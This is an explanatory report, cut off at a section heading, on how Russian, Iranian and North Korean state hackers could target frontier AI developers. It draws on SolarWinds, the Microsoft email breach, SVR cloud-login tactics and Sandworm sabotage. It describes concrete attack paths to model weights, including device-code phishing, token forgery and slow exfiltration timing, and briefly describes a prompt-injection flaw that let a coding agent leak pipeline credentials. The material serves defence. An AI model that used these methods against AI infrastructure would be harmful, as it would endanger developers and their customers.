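# Russian, Iranian and North Korean Cyber Programs as Threats to AI Developers

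## Who are these hackers, and what does an AI developer have that they could want?

Russia, Iran and North Korea each run state hacking programs, in which intelligence officers, soldiers and contractors break into foreign computer systems. Russia's hackers mostly spy, and some of them sabotage. Iran's hackers also spy, and they damage systems when the government wants to retaliate. North Korea's hackers steal money for the regime as well as carrying out more conventional espionage. The traditional targets of these programs are ministries, armies, power grids and banks. Frontier AI developers are a newer kind of target. These companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

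Russia, Iran and North Korea each have hackers in more than one agency, and what those hackers look for inside a network depends largely on their agency's mission.

| Country | Agency | Main mission | Best-known groups (other names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | SVR, the foreign intelligence service | Political and diplomatic espionage | APT29 (Cozy Bear, Midnight Blizzard) |
| Russia | GRU, military intelligence | Military espionage and sabotage | APT28 (Fancy Bear, Forest Blizzard); Sandworm (Seashell Blizzard) |
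| Russia | FSB, the security service | Espionage, including against diplomats posted in Russia | Turla (Venomous Bear, Secret Blizzard) |
| Iran | IRGC, the Revolutionary Guard | Espionage on officials, researchers and dissidents; disruption | Charming Kitten (APT35, Mint Sandstorm) |
| Iran | MOIS, the intelligence ministry | Espionage on governments and companies; destructive attacks | MuddyWater (Mango Sandstorm); Void Manticore (Red Sandstorm) |
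| North Korea | RGB, military intelligence | Theft of money, especially cryptocurrency; espionage | Lazarus (Diamond Sleet); BlueNoroff (Sapphire Sleet); Kimsuky (Emerald Sleet) |
| North Korea | Overseas IT-worker organisations, under several party and military bodies | Wages from remote jobs that the workers win under false identities | Jasper Sleet |

Some of these ties are firmer than others. *Russian bears in cyberspace*, a February 2026 overview from RIA, Estonia's state cybersecurity authority, links APT29 to the SVR, APT28 to the GRU and Turla to the FSB. A 2020 US indictment connects Sandworm to the GRU, naming six of its officers. US agencies and security companies have publicly connected the Iranian and North Korean groups to the bodies shown, but the boundaries between these groups are less clear, and Microsoft's public list of hacking groups gives only a country for each. Sometimes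 the agency is unknown. Dutch intelligence judges that a group called Laundry Bear is very likely sponsored by the Russian state, but RIA lists its affiliation as unknown.

### Why one group has several names

Security companies name the groups, each using its own scheme. Google's Mandiant numbers them as APTs, short for "advanced persistent threat". CrowdStrike uses animals, with bears for Russia, kittens for Iran and chollimas (winged horses of East Asian legend) for North Korea. Microsoft uses weather, with blizzards, sandstorms and sleet for the same three countries. The SVR's hackers are therefore called APT29, Cozy Bear and Midnight Blizzard. They are also called Cloaked Ursa, a name that Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* traces to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team.

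Security companies' names for hacking groups differ partly because of taste, but also because each company mainly sees what happens on its own customers' machines. CrowdStrike says researchers often hold different parts of the same puzzle or are working on different puzzles altogether. Two companies can therefore disagree about which activity belongs to a single group. In Microsoft's list, CrowdStrike's "Labyrinth Chollima" corresponds to four separate North Korean groups (Citrine, Diamond, Jade and Moonstone Sleet), so the names translate only roughly. The two companies had matched more than 80 groups by June 2025, when they began publishing a joint mapping. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* presents the mapping as a translation guide and rules out a single naming standard.

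Names also change as researchers learn more. Microsoft calls a newly noticed cluster of activity "Storm" plus four digits until it is confident who is behind it. Jasper Sleet, for example, was first called Storm-0287.

### How investigators decide who did it

Attribution is the judgement, made with varying confidence, that a particular group or state carried out an attack. Unit 42's published procedure is deliberately slow. Analysts first group related events, such as two banks receiving the same malicious file, into a cluster without saying who is responsible. They normally watch a cluster for at least six months before treating it as the work of one actor, and they assign a permanent name only once several reliable sources agree.

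Analysts use several kinds of evidence to identify intruders. One is infrastructure, meaning the servers and web addresses the intruders used. Attackers rent and abandon these quickly, so one matching address proves little, but an odd server configuration that recurs across campaigns is stronger evidence. Programmers also reuse their own code, so a shared quirk in malware can tie a new tool to an old one. Working hours help a little. If the intruders type commands from nine to six Moscow time and stop on Russian holidays, that suggests they are in Russia, but Istanbul and Riyadh are in the same time zone as Moscow, and Seoul and Tokyo are in the same one as Pyongyang. Analysts also look for mistakes, such as a developer's nickname left in a file, and ask who would want what the intruders took.

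Attackers can fake many of these clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea carried a forged component that imitated Lazarus, and early analysis pointed to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery, and US prosecutors later charged the six GRU officers over this attack and others.

Governments can add intercepted communications and human sources, which most companies lack. Even so, attribution gets harder as the question becomes more political. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and treats responsibility as partly a legal and political matter. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, similarly argue that forensic traces can often settle how intruders got in, but that analysts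 have to infer motive by proposing explanations and testing them.

Analysts express the remaining doubt as high, moderate or low confidence, grades that private companies have borrowed from US intelligence. High confidence generally means consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and few assumptions, according to Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, but a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but has little corroboration, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or of doubtful quality.

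When governments publicly attribute cyber operations, they cite evidence only some of the time and give a confidence level in only a few cases, according to a 2023 study by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank. *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) explains that US intelligence agencies withhold the full basis for a judgement because publishing it would expose sources and methods they still need. Outsiders therefore have to check whether companies with their own data reached the same conclusion.

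### What an AI developer holds

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the obvious target. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's involvement or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, treats them as an AI company's most valuable asset and cites costs that show why. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. Any government or company with enough servers could use stolen weights immediately. Their size offers some protection, since a file of several terabytes is hard to move out of a network unnoticed.

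Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished training methods and code that would help a rival build a comparable model, have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that an overheard phone call could be enough to give away an important technique. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months, so a thief might skip years of research. A stolen method can also improve every model its new owner trains afterwards, which stolen weights do less directly. But exploiting a stolen method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so the direct users would be well-equipped laboratories and the states behind them. A thief without those resources could sell or trade the secret.

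Customer conversations are also valuable, because people paste contracts, source code, medical questions and draft policy papers into chatbots. An intelligence service could search these conversations for particular officials or dissidents, and a criminal could look for blackmail material.

API (application programming interface) credentials are secret keys that other companies' software uses to identify itself when it sends requests to a model. Fraudsters can resell these keys, and hackers can use them to run a model under someone else's name and on someone else's bill.

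An access token does a similar job inside cloud services, letting a user or program in without entering the password again. A token can keep webmail logged in on a laptop from one week to the next, for example. A thief who copies it can often get in without the password or the code sent to the owner's phone. RIA reports that in 2024 Laundry Bear used a stolen login session to enter a Dutch police employee's account and collected work contact details from central systems.

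Hackers could also want a developer's computing capacity, the thousands of specialised chips on which it trains and runs its models. Thieves could use the chips to mine cryptocurrency or run a stolen model. A hostile state might prefer to disable them, either physically or with a wiper, which is malware or a misused administrative tool that destroys data or disables machines. A wiper could also destroy the company's code and research records.

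AI developers also ship ordinary software, including desktop apps and coding tools, which gives attackers a way to reach their customers. Automated systems called a build pipeline fetch the code, assemble it into a product and sign it for release. The pipeline signs the product with a secret key, and a matching code-signing certificate lets a computer check which company the program comes from. An attacker who stole the key could use it to pass malware off as a genuine AI app.

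The signature is worth stealing because users trust the software that carries it, and few inspect an update from a company they know. A spy could exploit that trust to get into a particular customer's network, and a thief could exploit it to empty customers' cryptocurrency wallets. An intrusion that reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust is called a supply-chain attack, and it can succeed even when the victims' own security is good.

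AI developers can also be victims of software supply-chain compromise, because they build their products from large amounts of other people's open-source code. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated this kind of attack as feasible for attackers at every skill level, including amateurs, and said the same of exploiting exposed credentials.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

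Those skill levels come from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it.

| Level | Typical operation | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
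| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professionals | 1 broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops them |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most |
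| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most |

The figures are illustrative, and RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum. OC3 groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees, who have little money but already have access, because RAND reasons that the two take a similar amount of investment to defend against. The budgets for OC4 and OC5 teams leave out the state infrastructure and legal cover behind them. A state that has already built its hacking tools also pays only the marginal cost of using them again.

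The scale rates single operations, although people sometimes call a whole country "an OC4 actor". When a capable group sends out untargeted phishing emails, that operation is OC2. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Placing a country on the scale therefore means asking what resources it would commit to a particular target.

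The defences quickly become expensive. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and are never stored on laptops, which is mostly basic security practice. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add formal compartments and an insider-threat program at level 3, and networks cut off from the internet at level 4. Level 5 bans remote work on the most sensitive material, restricts researchers' travel and may require them to live on site.

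RAND designed the scale around the theft of weights and excluded sabotage and the misuse of a model through its public interface, so a high security level doesn't mean a company could withstand a wiper. The upper levels are also the least certain. RAND's experts agreed much more about the capabilities of OC1 to OC3 attackers than about those of OC4 and OC5 attackers, and several national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

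The RAND framework has changed little since 2024. A revision in June of that year corrected formatting, added acknowledgments and made one addition to an appendix. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the approach to algorithmic secrets in July 2026, they reproduced both sets of levels unchanged. Outside RAND, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has begun to turn the top level into a detailed standard for AI data centres. The judgements about which attacks are feasible for which attackers still date from 2024, and RAND cautioned then that some of them could change substantially.

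## How does Russia's foreign intelligence service break into software suppliers and cloud accounts?

The SVR's hackers mostly want documents and email. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), they mainly target governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT service providers in the US and Europe, and their objectives rarely change. Service providers are useful targets because breaking into one can give the hackers access to its customers.

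### The SolarWinds operation

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps administrators monitor and manage their networks. US federal agencies used it widely. Such software has to communicate with much of the network it monitors, which makes it a good place for a spy to hide.

The hackers entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022). SolarWinds could not establish exactly how they got in. Its report *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* gives three likely explanations: exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords, or tricking an employee. For at least nine months the hackers used stolen credentials to study the company's development systems. They read some employees' email and collected files that SolarWinds believes contained source code.

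In October 2019 the hackers added test code to an Orion release to see whether they could alter it. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the real tampering to 20 February 2020.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a small program that the hackers put on a server SolarWinds used to build Orion. Whenever SolarWinds compiled Orion's source code into a finished program, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. Before each swap, it checked that the file was the version the hackers expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led SolarWinds' developers to investigate.

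The official copy of the source code therefore never changed, and a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Checking the signature wouldn't have exposed the backdoor either, because SolarWinds signed the software after compiling it, when the backdoor was already inside. The hackers therefore had little need to steal a signing key, though The Hacker News (2021) reported preliminary evidence that they had also compromised SolarWinds' code-signing systems.

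SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded one. Many were never in real danger because they didn't install the update or ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact its operators. SolarWinds later estimated that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser for cyber, gave a slightly higher count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). Either count is less than 1% of 18,000.

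In their *Joint Statement* (2021), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that the operation was an intelligence-gathering effort. But many of the companies made technology products that the hackers could use to launch further intrusions, and Neuberger said that access on this scale could become disruptive.

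#### Forged logins

In some of the networks they chose, the hackers targeted the system that verifies users' identities. Many organisations run a login server on their own premises. It checks an employee's password and any second proof of identity, then issues a signed token that cloud services accept. The cloud service checks only the signature and never receives the password.

According to Microsoft, the hackers used administrator rights to reach the certificate that signs these tokens. They could then forge a token for any user, including highly privileged ones. Changing that user's password would not have stopped them, because a forged token bypasses the password check and any second check. The US Department of Defense warned that cloud logins of this kind are only as secure as the in-house systems that sign the tokens.

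CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* reports that the hackers used this access to move into Microsoft cloud environments and set up ways back in that were hard to detect. Neuberger described the identity system as the hardest part of a network to clean up. Even after an organisation deletes the backdoor, an intruder may still be able to log in as its staff.

#### How long it took to notice

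The security company FireEye uncovered the operation after the hackers broke into its own systems. It detected that intrusion in November 2020, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, when FireEye told it about the compromised updates. By then, nearly ten months had passed since the first backdoored build. The hackers had gone unnoticed for almost two years, although they had removed their tampering tool from SolarWinds' systems in June.

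Before the breach was discovered, SolarWinds had investigated a problem at one customer, working with that customer and two outside security companies, but it suspected a connection only in hindsight. The hackers also worked through servers inside the United States, where US intelligence agencies mostly can't see into private networks, according to Neuberger. The US government named the SVR as responsible on 15 April 2021, according to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*.

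SolarWinds now builds each product in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid a mismatch.

### The break-in at Microsoft

In late November 2023 the SVR's hackers got into Microsoft's corporate systems by guessing a password. They used password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts to avoid the lockout that many guesses on one account usually trigger. The hackers were more careful than most and tried only a limited number of accounts, a few times each. They also sent their traffic through ordinary home internet connections, known as residential proxies, so the attempts seemed to come from unrelated households.

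One of the guessed passwords opened an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. The account had no multi-factor login, so the password alone was enough.

The hackers got from a test account to executives' email through an old test application. Applications in Microsoft's cloud can have their own permissions under OAuth, an open standard that lets a program reach data without the user's password. The hackers took over this application, which had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.

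Microsoft (2024) announced in January that the hackers had read a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of staff in its cybersecurity and legal teams. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about their own group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's security team detected them on 12 January 2024 by examining the mail system's activity logs. Risky Business News' *SVR hackers breach Microsoft* reports that the company removed them the next day, after they had had access for about seven weeks.

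The hackers kept attacking after Microsoft removed them, because they still had the stolen email. Microsoft (2024) reported in March that they were using secrets from the messages to try to get back in, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Customers had emailed some of these secrets to Microsoft, so the company had to warn them. The hackers also increased their password spraying in February to as much as ten times January's volume. Microsoft had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts.

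The January announcement had also reported no evidence of access to source code or AI systems. The March update superseded the statement about source code but didn't mention AI systems, so the only public finding about them dates from the first week of the investigation.

#### Why the hackers needed no software flaw

Microsoft says that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products. Its systems worked as designed: the login page accepted a correct password, the application used permissions that someone at Microsoft had once given it, and the mail system opened mailboxes to applications with the right role.

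The weakness was in old systems that Microsoft's current rules hadn't reached. Microsoft says that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure it had multi-factor login. Large companies have many old systems like this, and AI developers that have grown quickly probably have them too.

The two operations would rank far apart on RAND's scale. SolarWinds took a purpose-built tool, a rehearsal and months of work, which looks like OC4. An OC2 attacker could guess the password of a test account, although finding a route to the executives' mailboxes took more skill. The same agency did both, so defending only against its most advanced methods would be a mistake.

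### How the SVR gets into cloud accounts

In February 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access*, which explains that the SVR is adapting to its targets' move to the cloud. Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand endorsed the account. A company's own servers may have many exposed flaws that a hacker can exploit, whereas a cloud service mostly presents a login page, so the SVR has to log in.

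| What the SVR's hackers do | Why it works | What the NCSC recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the passwords of service accounts, which run software | No person is there to confirm a login, and the accounts often have broad permissions | Strong, unique passwords and only the permissions the software needs |
| Log in to accounts of people who have left | The company forgot to close them | Disable accounts when people leave, and review regularly |
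| Use stolen access tokens | A token works without the password | Keep sessions as short as practical |
| Send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one | People get tired or assume a fault | Use a login method that resists phishing and repeated prompts |
| Register their own device with the victim's cloud service | The service then accepts the device as the company's own | Let only authorised devices enrol |
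| Connect through residential proxies | The traffic looks like that of home users | Check application and device logs as well as internet addresses |

Inactive accounts can let hackers back in after a clean-up. In one case, the victim of a break-in forced all users to reset their passwords. The SVR's hackers regained access by logging in to inactive accounts and following the reset instructions.

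The NCSC also suggests creating decoy service accounts that no real program uses. Any login to one is suspicious, so an alert from these accounts is far more reliable than one triggered by an unusual internet address.

These measures are ordinary, but the NCSC thinks a good baseline of them can keep out even the SVR, the agency behind the SolarWinds compromise. Rules on enrolling devices have stopped the SVR in several cases, which is some evidence for this view, though nobody knows how many intrusions defenders missed. The NCSC also warns that the SVR has highly sophisticated tools for use after it gets in, so stopping the first login is very important.

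### Getting users to log the attacker in

More recently, the SVR's hackers have used a trick that doesn't require them to learn a password. It exploits device code login, which is designed for televisions and other equipment that can't show a normal sign-in page. The device displays a short code, which its owner types into a genuine sign-in page on a phone or laptop. The service then logs the device in.

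An attacker can request a sign-in code for their own machine and persuade someone else to enter it. The victim enters the code on a real Microsoft page and signs in as usual, which gives the attacker's machine access to the account. Multi-factor login doesn't prevent this, because the victim completes that step too. Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard has used this method since August 2024.

#### The campaign that Amazon disrupted in 2025

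Amazon's threat intelligence team found the hackers using device codes on a larger scale, according to AWS's *Amazon disrupts watering hole campaign by Russia’s APT29*. Amazon announced this on 29 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Stops Russian APT29 Watering Hole Attack Exploiting Microsoft Auth*. In a watering-hole attack, hackers compromise websites that their targets already visit. Here they added code to several legitimate sites to send about 10% of visitors to a page imitating the security checks of Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites. The page led visitors towards Microsoft's device-code login.

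The hackers tried to avoid attention. Most visitors saw nothing unusual, and the code set a cookie so that it wouldn't redirect anyone twice. A visitor who went back to check would probably have found a normal website.

Amazon isolated the servers that the hackers were using in its cloud, worked with Cloudflare and others to disrupt the fake sites, and passed information to Microsoft. The hackers moved to another cloud provider and registered new web addresses, and Amazon continued to track and disrupt them. The hackers had not compromised Amazon's own systems. Amazon does not say how many victims there were, and describes the campaign as an opportunistic attempt to reach a wider range of targets.

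#### Hotel Wi-Fi in 2026

By May 2026 the hackers were interfering with the Wi-Fi that travellers use. Microsoft (2026) calls this campaign CaptiveCrunch, after captive portals, the pages where guests sign in before they can go online. Microsoft found compromised networks at hotels and other venues in several countries, and the security company ReliaQuest also found them at conference centres. ReliaQuest thinks the hackers want corporate travellers' accounts.

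When a laptop joins one of these networks, it automatically checks for an internet connection. The hackers intercept the traffic and respond with a fake browser or operating system update, or a page telling the user how to fix a supposed problem. A user who follows the instructions installs malware. Since 16 July, some of the pages have led to a device-code login instead.

Microsoft describes three main tools:

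- CornFlake stays on the computer. It can record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam, listen through the microphone and copy files, including source code and encryption keys.
- ChocoShell steals what the operators need to enter cloud accounts: saved passwords, Microsoft 365 tokens, and the browser cookies that keep people logged in. It runs in the computer's memory and cleans up after itself.
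- FruitStone is the web-based control panel. Operators use it to watch infected computers, read what they have collected and build new versions of CornFlake. It looks like a company's cloud-management website, in case an outsider finds it.

ChocoShell matters most for cloud security, because the tokens it copies work even if the user logged in with a hardware key.

Microsoft attributes the campaign to a part of Midnight Blizzard, citing overlaps in technique and similar victims. It also observed the group using AI for a significant portion of the work. Microsoft is still investigating how the hackers got into the Wi-Fi systems. Many of the affected networks use similar equipment and management systems, which suggests the hackers may have reached a service that the venues share. If so, this was another supplier attack, and the hotels could have done little to prevent it.

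### What the same path would mean at an AI developer

Suppose a frontier AI developer keeps its model weights in cloud storage. The storage service decrypts the file for any identity with permission to read it, so a thief who controls one of those identities doesn't have to break the encryption. The developer therefore has to know which identities have that permission.

A list of everything with access to a model's weights would include a few engineers, but most of the entries would probably be software. Training jobs save copies of the weights as they go, the servers that answer customers have to load them, and backup programs may copy them. Each of these runs under a service account that no person logs in to.

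Some identities can't read the weights but can grant another account permission to read them, as the old test application did with mailboxes at Microsoft. Administrators can usually do this. Control of the login system gives an attacker even more power, since whoever controls its signing certificate can pose as anyone with access to the weights.

Suppliers add to the number of ways into an AI developer's systems. A product like Orion may hold credentials for the servers it monitors, and an outside login provider can authenticate a user as any employee. A build service may hold keys that let it install software on the machines that run the model.

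AI coding agents are starting to appear in build pipelines too, and they read text that strangers have written. In *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026), Microsoft describes a weakness it found in a tool for running Anthropic's Claude Code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and build code. The tool could expose the pipeline's secrets when the agent processed untrusted material, so a stranger could use a comment on a software project to obtain credentials.

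Based on the SVR's record, the table lists the likely steps in an attack on these identities, the control that counters each step, and what that control would miss.

| Step | Control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Log in as an engineer | Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or hardware key | Device codes, unless the company blocks them |
| Copy a token from a laptop | Short-lived tokens | Malware that stays on the laptop and copies the next token |
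| Use a forgotten account or application | Removal of old accounts and excess permissions | Service accounts that the company still needs |
| Act through a supplier | No access to the weights for monitoring and build tools | Suppliers that need access, including the cloud provider |
| Forge a login | Strong protection for the signing certificate, and monitoring of token use | An intruder with administrator rights over the login system |
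| Copy the weights out | Limits on outgoing data | Slow theft, and secrets that take up little space |

#### Stolen and forged logins

Phishing-resistant login uses a security key that checks the website's address, so it won't work on a fake Microsoft page. A device-code attack uses the real Microsoft page, so the key doesn't stop it. To prevent the attack, companies have to turn off device-code login, which Microsoft recommends blocking wherever possible. An AI developer could block it for everyone with access to the model weights, since they are unlikely to need to log in on a device such as a television.

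Short-lived tokens reduce the value of a single theft, because a token that expires after an hour is useless to an intruder the next day. Such tokens do much less against CornFlake, which stays on the machine and can wait for the user to log in again. The intruder could also work through the infected laptop, so that every request came from an approved device. It is safer to give staff separate computers for work on the weights, with no email or web browsing, and not to let those computers travel.

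Forged tokens are harder to deal with because the forger can make a new one whenever the old one expires, so short lifetimes give little protection. The company has to protect the signing certificate itself, ideally in hardware that signs tokens but never releases the key. It also has to look for tokens that its login server has no record of issuing. An intruder who controls the login server could still use that hardware to sign tokens.

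#### Accounts that have to stay open

Removing old accounts would have blocked the hackers' path through Microsoft, but an AI developer can't remove the accounts it uses every day. As long as the developer sells access to its model, some servers must be able to read the weights, and their credentials must renew automatically. An intruder who takes over one of these servers gets the renewed credentials too.

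A compromised supplier could deliver this kind of access through a signed update. The developer can't inspect the supplier's build pipeline, so it has to assume that an update will one day be malicious and limit what the product can reach. The SolarWinds breach gives some evidence that this works. Customers who ran Orion on servers without internet access also received the backdoor, but the hackers could not use it.

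#### Getting the data out

Limits on outgoing data make model weights harder to steal because the weights are so large, but the limits need to cover long periods, since a patient thief can stay below any alarm that looks only for sudden bursts. CornFlake uploads at most 1,000 files or 500 megabytes per cycle. At that rate, two terabytes would take 4,000 cycles. Microsoft doesn't state the length of a cycle, but at one an hour the theft would take about five and a half months, which is less time than the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed.

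The developer can't set a very low limit on total outgoing data either, because a popular service may legitimately send out as much data as its weights contain. A trillion tokens of answers, at roughly four bytes each, comes to four terabytes. Separate limits for each server are more practical, along with a rule that blocks the storage system from connecting to the internet. Administrators can usually change such rules, so an attacker with a stolen administrator account could remove the limit before starting the theft. Requiring a second person to approve the change would help.

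These limits do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, which employees discuss in email and chat. At Microsoft, the hackers targeted email first and later used what they found there to reach source code. Hackers could steal valuable research from an AI developer the same way, without accessing the storage that holds the weights.

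## Could Russia's military hackers sabotage AI data centres?

The SVR's hackers steal information and try to stay hidden. The GRU's Sandworm group also spies, but it is best known for sabotage. None of the attacks described here damaged an AI data centre, so the evidence of what Russian hackers could do to one comes from attacks on power companies, hospitals and a satellite network.

### Sandworm's record

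On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. They had emailed infected attachments to employees, then stolen passwords and used them to log in to the systems that control the grid. They opened the circuit breakers remotely, using the companies' own control software. Malware did not cause the blackout, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study by E-ISAC, a US electricity-security centre, and SANS, a training institute. The hackers may have had six months or more to explore the networks, and the study describes this long reconnaissance as their greatest strength.

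Power came back after several hours, although the hackers had tried to slow the repairs. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that they wiped computers, corrupted the devices that connect substation equipment to the network, and scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to switch off. Two months later, the companies were still running their networks under constraints, but E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers.

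A year later Sandworm cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time it used Industroyer, malware that can communicate directly with grid equipment.

NotPetya did far more damage than either blackout. In June 2017 Sandworm spread this wiper through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, according to the Slovak security company ESET. M.E.Doc's updates had contained a backdoor since at least April, so the attack took at least two months to prepare. Like the SolarWinds hack, it was a supply-chain attack, but the SVR chose which of its potential victims to break into. NotPetya spread automatically through company networks, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices.

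The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* reports nearly $1 billion in losses from NotPetya across just three victims, a Pennsylvania hospital system, a FedEx subsidiary and a large US drug manufacturer. The hospitals lost their most important computer systems for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* puts worldwide losses at up to $10 billion, a figure from a White House assessment that former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired* in 2018.

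On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. By Viasat's account, they entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the network's management system and used it to send commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The satellite was unharmed, but Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems, which took weeks. Thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote connection, though they kept generating. How long the hackers prepared is not public. Western governments blamed Russia, and some security researchers link the malware to Sandworm.

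### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber-response teams, compares the attacks to arson because the hackers aimed only to destroy and did not try to extort money.

| Target | What the hackers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
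| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Damaged controllers and communications equipment | Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating |
| A plant heating the homes of nearly half a million customers | Tried to wipe computers and overwrote parts of server disks | Security software stopped the wiper, and heating continued |
| A plant heating the homes of 50,000 people | Locked industrial controllers and reset network devices | A turbine and a water treatment system stopped briefly, but customers kept heat and power |

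The hackers also attacked a manufacturer that had no connection to the energy sites.

Every firewall at the wind and solar farms had a remote login page that was open to the internet and required only a password. Much of the equipment behind the firewalls still had its factory passwords. The hackers loaded corrupted firmware onto some controllers, which made the controllers restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. They also reset the devices that link older equipment to the network, then gave them new passwords and unreachable addresses to delay repairs. Sandworm had attacked the same kind of device in Ukraine ten years earlier.

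CERT Polska found intruders at the larger heating plant between March and July, although it could not fully confirm that they were the same people who attacked later in the year. In December the hackers used the plant's system for managing Windows computers to distribute a wiper called DynoWiper. It had started on more than 100 machines when security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. A modified version also failed.

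#### How the hackers reached the smaller plant

The attack on the smaller plant came to light only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces it back to one of the wind farms, where the hackers took over a router. The router had a SIM card for a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. Any device on the network could contact any other. The hackers began scanning the network on 18 December and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password. Through that controller they could reach the plant's machinery.

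The hackers spent a week exploring the plant's network. On the morning of the attack, they switched controllers to stop mode and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them. Starting at about 7:30, while the hackers were still in the network, staff restored the controllers' factory settings and reloaded saved copies of their programs. The plant at first blamed a contractor's engineers because maintenance was under way. CERT Polska investigated anyway because it knew about the other attacks.

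#### How close Poland came to a blackout

Nobody lost power, but officials disagreed about how serious the danger was. A Polish minister said the country had come very close to a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the attack had never threatened the transmission network, according to the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure*.

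The technical evidence is closer to Tusk's view. CERT Polska says the hackers could have interrupted generation at the wind and solar farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the grid at the time. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million is for the larger plant's heat customers. Losing heat in a snowstorm would still have been dangerous.

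#### The GRU or the FSB?

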